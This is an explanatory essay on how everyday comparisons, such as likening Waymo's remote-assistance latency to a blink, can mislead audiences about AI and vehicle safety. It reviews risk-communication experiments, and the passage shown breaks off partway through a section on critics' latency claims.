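# Misleading everyday comparisons in technical claims about AI safety

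## What makes a comparison misleading

People who build AI systems and automated vehicles often have to explain a technical number to listeners who have never worked with such numbers. They usually do this with a comparison, which here means a statement that explains a technical quantity by relating it to something the listener already knows, called the comparator. For example, an engineer likens a delay to the blink of an eye, a company compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, or a laboratory describes a test score as doctorate-level. A comparison is misleading if it leads a reasonable listener to a false conclusion that bears on the decision at hand, even if every number in it is correct.

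In *A new definition*, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation similarly objects when someone uses statistics to make an otherwise accurate descriptive statement that the wider evidence does not support. Suppose interest rates fell between March and April but were still higher than at the start of the year. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct, "interest rates are falling" could mislead, and "interest rates are at an all-time low" is wrong.

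Whether a comparison is misleading depends on what a person with little specialist knowledge will understand by it, even if the speaker can later defend another reading. In late 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that "debt is falling". The claim had some basis, since an official forecast had public debt falling as a share of GDP, though only from 2024–25, and a revision to GDP had slightly lowered the ratio in the latest months. But in October 2023 the ratio was still at a record 97.8%. The UK's statistics regulator judged that an ordinary person would have taken the words to mean that debt was already falling, or that government decisions had lowered it, and neither was true.

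### Why bare numbers need help

Most people have a good sense of how long three feet is, but *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), written for chemical plant managers, notes that they have no similar sense of a lifetime risk of 0.047 (about 1 in 21).

People seem to largely ignore numbers they cannot judge. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Students who saw only one had no idea whether its number of entries was large or small, so they went by the cover and, on average, offered more for the smaller dictionary. A second experiment used job candidates who differed in their grades and in how many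 programs they had written in a particular computer language. Students rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. Grades scored 3.7 and the number of programs scored 2.1, and students again gave the less clear figure less weight when they saw a candidate alone. The participants were students judging books and programmers, so the results may not apply to legislators weighing risks. Still, the finding is a good reason to compare an unfamiliar number with something, though it doesn't show which comparison to choose.

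Buyers of AI systems regularly meet such numbers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public bodies about their AI products, quotes an office chatbot supplier who reported 79.5% precision against a target of 90%, without explaining how it was measured. The study graded the vendors' answers on a three-point scale, and none earned the top grade, which required a description of the method as well as the results. Even a well-documented score can mislead a newcomer. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) points out that machine translation specialists learn from long experience what quality of translation to expect from a given score. Someone without that experience may take a high score to mean that no dangerous errors remain.

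A speaker also cannot rely on the audience to work out what a comparison means. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 25% of adults aged 16 to 65, on average across the participating OECD countries, are at the two lowest levels of numeracy. Adults at the higher of these levels can handle common fractions and percentages in one- or two-step problems. Checking a comparison requires roughly the ability to reflect critically on whether a set of data supports a claim. That ability is part of the description of the highest level, which 1.7% of adults reach.

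### Size, acceptability and capability

People use comparisons to show how big a quantity is, whether a risk is acceptable, or how capable a system is. Each purpose needs different evidence, so a comparison that is sound for one can be very misleading for another.

In an invented example, a hospital wants software to set insulin doses, and the supplier has good evidence that a patient's chance of serious injury from a wrong dose is 1 in 100,000 per stay. Suppose an amateur footballer's chance of serious injury is 1 in 10,000 per season. The hospital can fairly say that the dosing risk per stay is a tenth of the injury risk from a season of amateur football. A patient who had imagined a risk of about 1 in 100 would then have a much better idea of its size.

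The hospital's spokesman then adds that nobody who plays football has grounds to object. The football figure is correct, but it has no bearing on whether to replace the pharmacists. Pharmacists now set the doses, with a 1 in a million chance of injury. If the hospital treats 20,000 such patients a year, the software would injure about one of them every five years, and the pharmacists about one every fifty. Footballers also choose to play and can stop.

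Covello and colleagues describe the classic mistake of telling residents at a public meeting that a plant's emissions are less risky than their drive to the meeting. The audience hears that the smaller risk must be more acceptable and that people who drive have given up their right to complain, but neither conclusion follows. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can control it and whether it could end in catastrophe, and a ratio of two probabilities leaves these factors out.

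Some advocates of risk comparisons have wanted to use them to decide which risks to ignore and how much to reduce the others. In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) reject this use but accept the more modest aim of giving perspective on a risk's size. Their position seems right. Size matters when a society sets its priorities, since a risk that injures nobody in a century deserves less money than one that injures hundreds a year. But it is only one consideration, and a speaker who presents it as the whole case is deciding for the listener what to do about the risk. The Office for Statistics Regulation rules only on descriptive statements, for the related reason that two audiences can believe the same figure and want opposite things done about it.

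Comparisons can also mislead about capability, because ability depends on circumstances. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A test result is evidence of an ability only so far as the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures that ability. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) gives an example of poor construct validity, in which an AI system that succeeds on a simple test may flounder when a citizen writes an ambiguous letter. Saying that such a system "performs like an experienced clerk" would describe its test score well enough but give a poor idea of its capability.

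### Terms for rates, delays and scores

The hospital can supply most of the examples for the statistical terms that comparisons rely on.

A rate is a number of events divided by a measure of the opportunity for them, such as doses given or miles driven, and the speaker chooses the measure. If dosing software gets 12 of 60,000 doses wrong, its error rate is 1 in 5,000 doses. If each patient receives ten doses and nobody suffers two mistakes, the same mistakes affect 1 in 500 patients. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds ten times worse.

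An error rate is the share of cases that a system gets wrong, here 0.02% of doses. It counts a dose slightly too low and a dose ten times too high equally, so it usually helps to ask what counts as an error. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that contain what the check is meant to find. If 1 prescription in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, the base rate is 0.1%, and a checking program that approved every prescription without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

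Latency is the time a signal or a response takes. One-way latency covers only one direction, and doubling it does not always give the round-trip time. *A One-way Delay Metric for IPPM* (Almes et al., 1999), an early internet standard, explains that data may go out by one route and come back by another.

The median is the middle value when all the values are sorted by size, and the worst-case figure is the value in the worst cases, such as the slowest responses. Suppose five responses take 90, 100, 110, 120 and 900 milliseconds. The median is 110, the average is 264 and the worst case is 900. A speaker could truthfully call any of these the system's response time.

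A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking them. The benchmark score is usually the percentage of correct answers. An uncertainty interval is the range of values that are plausible given the data and stated assumptions. For example, a system that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly scores 80%. If those questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the usual 95% interval for its performance on the whole set is about 72% to 88%.

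NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions the test included. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test while the evidence that one is better at that kind of question remains weak.

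### Four faults

The simplest fault is a false number, such as a misread table entry or a figure for the wrong year. Checking the original source reveals the mistake. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Misleadingness* (2021) treats false statements as simple cases in which the speaker should correct the error and there is little need to ask whether it misleads.

A true number for the wrong quantity is harder to spot, because it passes that check. Court and colleagues studied an emergency call centre in Ohio that had introduced automatic translation for people who text 911, advertised as having capabilities in 55 languages. That count may be accurate, but it doesn't tell a resident in trouble whether the software can handle messages as people really write them. Two colleagues of the researchers tried it in Arabic and Nepali, and both had difficulty. The software recognised Nepali only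 in the Devanagari script, whereas most of the area's Nepali speakers text almost only in Latin letters. It was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. Similarly, in British politics, Sunak claimed to have cleared the backlog of asylum decisions by the end of 2023. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that this was true, at best, of an older "legacy" group of cases. At that date, 98,345 applications were still waiting for an initial decision.

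Sometimes both numbers in a comparison are true and describe the right quantity, but they were measured under different conditions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Scottish Government compared an infection rate from a Scottish modelling report with one from the Office for National Statistics' infection survey. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the two sources could not be compared numerically without caveats. Comparisons between people and AI systems can have the same fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model's benchmark score is too high if its training data included the questions, a problem known as data contamination. Comparing that score with those of people who saw the questions for the first time would be unfair to the people. Readers need to know how each number was produced to find this fault, and press releases seldom give enough detail.

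The remaining fault is a sound comparison that leads people to an unsupported conclusion, as the football comparison did. The Ohio call centre is also an example of this. Court and colleagues observe that people who introduce machine translation often contrast it with no language help at all, and by that standard the software may well be an improvement. But US law already obliges emergency services to provide language access, and the city had human interpreters for voice calls, who helped with about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024. The staff meant the texting service as an addition and still prefer voice calls, which let them hear distress and background noise. One local news report nonetheless presented the service as something callers could use "instead of relying on language interpreters", which suggested that it was better than an interpreter, although nobody had tested that.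 Somebody had to ask what listeners would conclude and then look for evidence on that point, because checking the figures more carefully would not have helped.

A comparison can be misleading even if the speaker did not mean to deceive. The Office for Statistics Regulation judges whether a claim is misleading by its likely effect on the audience. It dropped intention from its test after the regulators and philosophers it consulted agreed that intent is hard to establish and that rulings on it would cause needless controversy. Judging by effect is also more useful for comparisons, since an honest engineer can make any of these mistakes and leave the listener with the same false belief.

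People make these mistakes as easily when warning as when reassuring. Covello and colleagues noted that company spokespeople mostly use risk comparisons to reassure, but their manual also tells managers to offer comparisons that show when a risk is serious. An opponent of the hospital's software might correctly say that it is ten times as dangerous as the pharmacists. A listener would still be wrong to conclude that injuries will be common, because the difference is about nine extra injuries per million patients.

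## Deciding whether to use a comparison: what experiments have found

Readers may ignore an unfamiliar number given on its own, but a comparison may lead them to a false conclusion. Experiments help writers choose between the two. Computer scientists have mostly tested whether comparisons help people grasp how big something is, with encouraging results. Psychologists have tested comparisons between risks, and their results are more mixed.

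### Comparisons that convey size

Researchers who build writing tools call this kind of comparison a "numerical perspective". *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that $330 billion is about $1,000 for each person in the United States, and summarises the main earlier experiments.

Barrio and colleagues (2016) had people recruited online write comparisons for numbers in news articles, then tested a handful of the comparisons in randomised experiments. The comparisons made readers substantially better at recalling numbers, estimating them and detecting errors in them. A comparison could help with errors because a reader who remembers that a programme costs $1,000 per person may notice when a later article prints "million" instead of "billion", which would make the cost $1 per person.

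Riederer and colleagues (2018) tested comparisons for the areas and populations of countries, which search engines often show as bare figures. For example, they compared 100 million acres to the area of California. The comparisons improved comprehension, and the benefits lasted up to six weeks. Hullman and colleagues (2018) compared weights, lengths and volumes to those of everyday objects (28 pounds is about the weight of a microwave oven). These comparisons also improved comprehension, and readers generally found them helpful.

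To find out which kind of comparison to choose, Cao and colleagues took sentences containing dollar amounts from the *New York Times* and produced three comparisons for each amount. The first method simply divided the amount by the US population. The second compared it with familiar items that online workers had suggested. The third, the most elaborate, searched more than 4,000 reference amounts for one that suited the subject of the sentence. For a $100 million cut to the US military budget, the three methods gave about 30 cents per person, the cost of a high-end private jet, and about 0.01% of the military budget.

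The researchers then asked 62 people to imagine they were writing the articles and to choose one comparison, or none, for each of 17 sentences. They chose the per-person figure 24% of the time, the context-matched comparison 24%, the online workers' suggestion 17% and no comparison 35%. So dividing by the population was about as popular as the elaborate system, and it became more popular as the amounts grew from millions to trillions. But people's preferences differed a good deal, and the experiment didn't test whether the comparisons would help readers understand the articles.

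The same project shows that a comparison can seem helpful and still be inaccurate. Online workers proposed 145 familiar items, and other workers rated 71 of them as acceptably helpful and familiar. Only 34 of those 71 then passed a check in which people looked up the item's price and had to find a figure within 20% of the intended amount. Some everyday things make poor comparisons because they vary too much. A car, for instance, may cost $15,000 or more than $100,000.

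Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Numbers*, built a tool that suggests comparisons using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They reported that its comparisons improved comprehension in a test with 80 people. Their opening example, taken from a headline, is that the world buys 1.3 billion plastic bottles a day, "stacking up to the height of half the Eiffel Tower". This makes sense only for a heap. If each bottle is 20 centimetres tall, a single stack would reach 260,000 kilometres, about two-thirds of the way to the Moon. A few lines later the paper gives the number as 1.3 million, and the comparison evidently didn't help anyone notice the error.

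None of these experiments asked participants to judge safety, meaning whether a danger was tolerable. Participants recalled, estimated or checked quantities such as areas, weights and budgets. The work closest to a practical decision in Cao and colleagues' review is Larrick and Soll (2008), which found that people made better choices when they saw fuel consumption in gallons per 100 miles instead of miles per gallon. The change of unit makes it clear that going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 25 to 50 saves only 2. Even these choices didn't require people to judge what was tolerable, because everyone could agree that using less fuel was better.

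### The 1988 ranking of risk comparisons

Much of the research on risk tests the advice that Covello and colleagues gave to chemical plant managers. Their manual sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks by how readily the plant's neighbours are likely to accept them.

| Rank | Comparators | Example, for a plant's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time; an official standard; another estimate of the same risk | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
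| 2 | The risk of not acting; another solution to the same problem; the same risk elsewhere | Burning the waste carries one risk and burying it another |
| 3 | The peak risk at some time or place; the risk of the same harm from all sources | The town's yearly lung cancer cases would rise from 500 to 500.15 |
| 4 | Costs; benefits; risks to workers; other risks from the plant; other causes of the same disease | The emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon does |
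| 5 | An unrelated risk | The emissions are less dangerous than driving without a seatbelt |

The order reflects how much each comparison strains listeners' trust. A comparison with last year's emissions is obviously relevant, but listeners are likely to resent one with the drive to a meeting.

Some unrelated risks make worse comparisons than others. The manual lists choice, control, the chance of a catastrophe, dread, newness and familiarity among the things that matter most to people when they judge a risk. Food additives are a poor comparison for emissions, but they don't clash badly with these concerns. Driving without a seatbelt is much worse, since the driver chooses the risk, knows about it and can end it at any time. Peanut butter, which can contain a natural poison called aflatoxin, may be worse still. Parents don't think of it as dangerous, so they are likely to find the comparison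 patronising and hard to believe.

The manual allows managers to use a low-ranking comparison, with caution, if nothing else will make the point. It bases its ranking on experience and does not test it. In a later note on the chapter, Sandman calls its conclusions "seat-of-the-pants" and accepts that research has not supported all of them. He still stands by the warning about the worst comparisons, especially when people are outraged.

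A highly ranked comparison can still be unsound. "40% lower than before" is a first-rank comparison, but the neighbours can't tell from it whether the remaining risk is large. A second-rank comparison between burning and burying waste could mislead if the company leaves out a third method safer than both, an omission the manual warns against.

### Tests of the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups of people to judge how acceptable the manual's examples were, one for each of the 14 kinds of comparison. The examples were set in a scenario involving the manager of a plant that used ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The researchers found no correlation between people's judgements and the manual's ranks.

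Comparisons with unrelated risks did surprisingly well. Roth's group offered a possible explanation, which Slovic and colleagues repeated in their commentary on the study. The manual's example of an unrelated comparison included a statement that its only purpose was to put the risk in context, and it did not claim that the risk was acceptable. Many real comparisons have no such disclaimer. The scenario was also calm and friendly, and Slovic and colleagues expected a hostile audience to react worse to unrelated comparisons.

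Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested that expectation on over 200 New Jersey residents. He repeated the original scenario and added one with a local plant, a conflict and a manager the townspeople did not know. The ratings did not correlate with the ranks in either scenario. People who had more reason to be hostile, such as those who lived near industry or said the scenario made them angry, did not agree with the manual any better than others did. Over half of the ratings were positive, and individuals differed so widely that Johnson doubted whether any single order of preference exists.

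These results are strong evidence against the ranking as a prediction of what audiences will like, but weaker evidence against the reasoning behind it. The studies used one example of each kind of comparison, so they could not separate the effect of the kind from the effect of the manual's wording. Participants also only read about an angry town, which is very different from living in one. And they rated how acceptable the statements were, which doesn't show what they concluded from them, since people may like a comparison that misleads them.

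### The asbestos trial

For one experiment, Slovic and colleagues recruited 117 people through an advertisement in a community newspaper and asked them to act as jurors and reach a verdict in an imaginary case. A company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school and was accused of exposing students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All the jurors read about asbestos and its dangers, and learned that, according to an authoritative source, three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 per million, or about 1 in 4.3 million.

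One group of 30 people, who received no further information, didn't see the figure as tiny. They rated the risk at 3.53 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), and 54% found the company guilty.

Another group, of 27, also saw a table of deaths per million people from various causes:

| Activity | Deaths per million |
|---|---:|
| Smoking a pack a day for 20 years | 88,000 |
| One diet drink with saccharin a day for a lifetime | 170 |
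| Chest X-rays | 41 |
| Four tablespoons of peanut butter a day | 11 |
| Living in a brick house | 4 |
| Attending the school for three years | 0.23 |

This group received the table along with testimony from an expert witness for the company, who pointed out how small the school's risk was and said they would have had no concern about sending family members there. The group's average rating was 2.48, and only 30% found the company guilty.

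The remaining 60 jurors read all of this and then a reply from an opposing expert. This witness objected that an average concentration hides peaks, for example during repairs, and, more fundamentally, that accepting one risk does not commit anyone to accepting a smaller one. The witness argued that even a very small risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit or if a safer alternative exists, and that the children had no choice about attending. The witness conceded that the risk might be very low. Yet the average rating was 3.53, the same as in the group that never saw the table, and 52% found the company guilty.

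So the comparison had a marked effect, and a short critique removed it. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the table, because the jurors who saw it also read an expert's reassurance. There is some evidence from the first group, who looked at the table after giving their verdicts and then answered again. Their average risk rating fell from 3.53 to 2.13, but the share who found the company guilty fell only from 54% to 45%. The table may have mainly changed how large they thought the risk was, or they may have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given. The groups were also small. With 27 jurors, the 95% uncertainty interval around the 30% runs from about 16% to 48%.

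Neither witness mentioned that the table's rows cover different lengths of time. The table makes the diet drinks look about 740 times as dangerous as the school, but it compares a lifetime of drinks with three years of lessons. If the risk from the drinks builds up evenly over 70 years, three years of them would cause about 7 deaths per million, or about 32 times the school's figure. The school still comes out far safer, but the table exaggerates the difference more than twentyfold.

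*Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the trial with the same materials. The comparison again lowered people's estimates of the risk and their readiness to convict, and the critique again raised them, but both effects were much weaker and changed only a minority of judgements. Demographic differences mattered more, as did existing beliefs, such as how likely people thought cancer was after contact with a carcinogen.

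Johnson also tried a version in which the company's expert dismissed the likely criticisms in advance. This seemed to "inoculate" the jurors, who were then less likely to change their minds when they read the critique, even though the critic had a good point about acceptability. This technique is useful for defending a sound comparison, but audiences should worry that a speaker could also use it to protect a misleading one.

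### Radiation in food after Fukushima

The jurors in these trials gave opinions, but Murakami, Nakatani and Oki (2016) asked a question with a correct answer in *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*. In December 2015, nearly five years after the Fukushima nuclear accident, they surveyed 9,249 residents of Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka about radioactive caesium in food.

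A year's food in Tokyo contained only enough caesium for a radiation dose of 0.0010 millisieverts, which the researchers converted into 0.004 extra cancer deaths per 100,000 people. Each participant saw one of 15 versions of this information, and about 300 people saw each version. The simplest version gave only the dose. Others added the cancer risk or the loss of life expectancy, and most included a comparison from one of the manual's five ranks. The comparisons ranged from the legal limit for food, in the first rank, to smoking, in the fifth.

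Participants said whether they had an intuitive understanding of the risk. They also compared it with the yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, choosing from five answers that ranged from "higher" down to the correct one, "about 1/1000".

Every version that added something to the dose made people feel they understood better, roughly doubling or tripling the odds that they would say so. The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who don't, so tripling them turns 20% into 43%. Stating the cancer risk without a comparison had this effect too. But only the version that both gave the cancer risk and compared the radiation with smoking made people more likely to choose the correct answer. It raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.55, enough to turn 30% into 40%. Neither the smoking comparison nor the cancer risk improved people's answers without the other.

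One first-rank comparison harmed understanding among people who regarded radiation as a poorly understood danger. Reading that studies had so far found no clear health effects below 100 millisieverts quadrupled their odds of claiming to understand the risk and cut their odds of a correct answer by 28%. A second-rank comparison, with doses in other prefectures, made participants overall more likely to call the risk large. A comparison with smoking, from the bottom rank, caused no detectable distrust of the information.

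The experiment is weak evidence that everyone should compare radiation with smoking. The correct answer was also the lowest one on offer, so any message that made the risk seem smaller could lead more people to choose it, whether or not they had understood the message. The researchers also gave the successful combination only to people in Tokyo, and not to residents of Fukushima, who had the most at stake.

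Trust mattered at least as much as the choice of comparison. People who trusted the central government had 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly and twice the odds of accepting the risk, while most of the comparisons made no clear difference to acceptance. This fits the argument in *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a conceptual paper, that people decide whether to tolerate a risk based on whom they trust and whether the arrangement is fair, as well as how dangerous it seems.

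### Covid-19 and flu

People also make comparisons of their own. In March 2020, Bruine de Bruin, Carman and Parker asked 6,534 American adults which other diseases came to mind when they thought of Covid-19 (*Mental associations with COVID-19 and how they relate with self-reported protective behaviors*, 2021). Seasonal flu was the most common answer, given by 59%. Those who mentioned it tended to report taking fewer precautions, such as avoiding crowds, while those who mentioned pneumonia, Ebola or the related diseases SARS and MERS tended to report taking more.

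This was a survey, so it can't show that thinking of flu made anyone careless. The link with flu was also less robust than some of the others once the researchers allowed for demographic differences, perceived risk and the other diseases people named. Still, readers may make their own comparison even when a writer offers none. If most readers already have a poor comparison in mind, it may be better to discuss it openly. The paper also mentions earlier research on smallpox, which found that likening it to chickenpox can help people understand how it spreads but can also wrongly suggest that it mostly affects children.

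Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, tested flu as a comparison while designing an online tool to tell people in the UK their own chance of dying if they caught Covid-19. In interviews, seven out of eight people thought a comparison with flu would be useful, while five out of six found the risk of accidental injury irrelevant.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 2,500 people, who saw an invented result in one of five formats. One format showed the risk of dying from flu on the same scale, and others showed the risks of Covid-19 to people of various ages or no comparison. In their planned tests, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between formats after correcting for the number of tests. Almost everyone in the interviews had called the flu comparison useful, but the experiment did not show a benefit. Looser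 analyses gave conflicting results on whether it helped people report the risk correctly, and it made no clear difference to whether people would worry more about Covid-19 than about flu.

An earlier experiment in the same project, with 700 people, shows that context can outweigh a stated number. Some participants read that a man of 85 with diabetes and a heart condition had a 0.1% chance of dying if he caught the disease, and that a healthy man of 30 had a 20% chance. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the descriptions and figures. On average, people rated the older man's risk as higher, although the stated figure was 200 times lower. They may sensibly have suspected that the figures were wrong, but a writer still can't assume that readers will follow the number when a vivid description suggests the opposite.

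### Making the choice

Writers have good reason to use a comparison when they only want to convey how large a number is, and dividing the number by something familiar, such as the population, is a sensible first attempt. Some numbers are clear without a comparison. When Cao and colleagues asked people in a follow-up study to explain their choices, about a tenth of the answers were that the number was already clear.

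For risks, the experiments give no grounds for choosing or ruling out a comparator by its rank. The listener's decision is a better guide. A comparison between the hospital's dosing software and its pharmacists would fall in the manual's second rank, because it compares two solutions to the same problem. But the reason to prefer it to the football comparison is that it bears on the hospital's choice, even if an audience enjoys hearing about football more.

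Sometimes only a comparison with an unrelated risk will convey how small or large a danger is. The writer should then state the risk itself next to the comparison and say that the comparison is only about size. The Fukushima survey gives some support for stating the risk itself, though it tested only one combination in one city. The case for saying that the comparison is only about size rests on good reasoning and a plausible guess about why people in Roth and colleagues' study rated the unrelated comparison so well. In a dispute, the writer should also expect an opponent to attack the inference that a small risk is acceptable, and the asbestos trials suggest that this can succeed.

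Favourable reactions are weak evidence that a comparison works. In the Fukushima and Covid-19 research, people felt helped by comparisons that did not measurably improve their answers. A test of a comparison on listeners therefore needs to include a question with a right answer.

None of these experiments concerned the safety of an AI system or an automated vehicle, so applying their findings to AI takes a further step. The participants were mostly members of the public or paid online workers, who may react differently from legislators and regulators. Responses can also change quickly, even within one country. In *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) showed news items about Covid-19 to people in Japan in August 2023 and found no significant effect on how likely they thought they were to catch it. A similar experiment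 that April, just before the government ended the emergency, had found large effects. The items were verbal warnings and reassurances, not comparisons, but a comparison tested before a major accident could easily work differently when reused after it.

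## Comparing a delay with a familiar moment

In February 2026, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, gave legislators a comparison of this kind, likening a communication delay to the blink of an eye. When the software in a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. This is called remote assistance because the person only gives advice while the car keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines.

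On 3 February the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to Waymo and six other companies. Markey was worried that remote agents might see outdated images and give unsafe advice. He asked for the average and worst-case times at each centre, first from a car's request until a human began to deal with it, and then from the human's intervention until the car acted.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, signed the company's reply of 17 February. He put the median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. He added, "for context", that a blink typically lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds.

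The comparison is a fair guide to size, since few people know what 250 milliseconds feels like and everyone has blinked. But a reader could easily conclude that help arrives in the blink of an eye, which is false, or that the delay must be harmless because drivers blink all the time, which doesn't follow. Blinks also vary so much in length that both of Waymo's figures fall within the range. Markey wanted to know whether overseas agents were slower, and the comparison obscures that their latency is two-thirds higher.

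### Checking the number

The car sends a request, the system finds a free agent, the agent studies the scene and answers, the answer travels back, and the car checks it and acts. Waymo's latency figure covers only the transmission. McNamara wrote plainly that it excludes the time to assign a request, review it and respond. This is the usual technical meaning of latency, and Markey had used the word more loosely. Even so, Waymo gave a true number for a different quantity from the one he had asked about.

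McNamara came closest to an answer elsewhere in the letter, where he put the average time from request to advice, including transmission and the agent's thinking, at "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, it is as long as 12 to 50 blinks. He gave this estimate of the total twice, so he did not hide it, but a reader who sees only the blink comparison will miss it.

Even "transmission" can mean several things. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) divides the delay in remote driving into the time from camera to screen and the time from command to motion. A figure for the network alone omits much of both. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured 413 milliseconds between turning the steering wheel and seeing the effect on their driving simulator's screen, before adding any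 network delay. The total delays in their "100" and "300 millisecond" conditions were therefore roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. In a real-vehicle test reported in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the steering took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a command, largely because of the vehicle's own steering system.

The next check is whether the figure covers one direction or both. If both directions take equally long, Waymo's medians imply round trips of about 300 milliseconds for US centres and 500 for those abroad, and 500 is longer than the longest blink in McNamara's range. But the directions can differ greatly. Motional, another of the seven companies, reported 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. The round trip is therefore 380 milliseconds, whereas doubling either figure would give 600 or 160.

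Markey had also asked for the worst case, but Waymo gave only medians, which do not show how slow the slowest messages are. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, latency is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Variation itself can be a problem. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis of ITS-G5 and Cellular Networks* (2026) cites earlier research in which highly variable delays impaired remote driving more than small, stable ones did, though not every experiment has found this.

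The last thing to check is what the car does during the delay. This determines how much the other figures matter and whether a popular alternative to the blink comparison is any better.

### Turning the delay into a distance

Engineers and critics often convert a delay into the distance a car covers in that time. In 250 milliseconds, a car covers about 2.8 metres at 25 mph and about 7.3 metres at 65 mph. Unlike the comparison with a blink, this one takes the car's speed into account.

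Converting a delay into distance suits remote driving. When a remote driver brakes for a hazard, their view of it is already out of date, and the car keeps its speed until the command arrives. The relevant delay is therefore the round trip, and at 65 mph a car travels about 14.5 metres in 500 milliseconds. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. At that speed, a half-second round trip would add about 2.2 metres, but Tesla gave Markey no latency figure from which to calculate the actual distance.

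For remote assistance, converting the delay into distance can mislead as badly as comparing it with a blink, but in the opposite direction. The car's own software still monitors the road and can brake during the delay, but "The car travels seven metres before the message arrives" suggests that nobody is controlling the car. If the car has already stopped, the distance is zero however slow the network is. Motional wrote that its cars typically request help when stationary or moving very slowly.

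A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows that the remote agent may have little to do with braking. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The agent phoned the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb, so a faster connection to the agent would not have made the car brake sooner.

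The conversion can also make the delay look too small. A car moving at 25 mph would travel 2.8 metres during the network delay alone, but 56 metres during a five-second exchange, and by then the agent's advice might no longer fit the scene.

### Why remote assistance can tolerate delay

Waymo's main defence, which does not depend on the comparison with a blink, is that its cars steer, brake and avoid collisions themselves. McNamara wrote that they resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent answers. They can reject an agent's advice, and if the connection fails, they are meant to find a safe place to pull over. He said that Waymo had never used remote driving, because it is far more sensitive to latency.

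This is a strong argument, because a delay can cause a crash when someone is driving the car remotely, but should usually just hold the car up when they are only giving it advice. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made the same argument to Markey and added that its cars would not act on advice that conflicted with what their sensors detected.

Interiano (2026) gave no latency figure in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, written on behalf of Aurora, which makes driverless trucks. He instead described a requirement that a truck must remain safe even if the agent never replies, for example by pulling off the motorway. Withholding the figure was unhelpful, but the requirement answers a safety question better than a comparison with a blink does, because a regulator can test it by cutting the connection and watching what the truck does.

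The companies' letters mostly describe how their systems are designed to behave and give little data on how they actually behave. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo's "vast majority" still leaves some questions that the car could not resolve alone, and the agent's speed and accuracy matter most for those.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that pulling over when the connection fails shows that the cars rely on timely advice. Pulling over shows that a car may need advice to continue its journey, not that it needs advice to avoid a crash. But the report also objects, fairly, that the companies' argument assumes a car can reach a safe place unaided. Waymo has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. The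 company had never used it outside training. In such a case, a delay of many seconds would leave the car exposed to traffic, but an extra tenth of a second would hardly matter.

### The critics' 300 milliseconds

Markey's side also used a misleading comparison. His February letter cited research showing that latency "as small as 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance". The later report described this as a finding that 300 milliseconds "can make remote driving dangerous".

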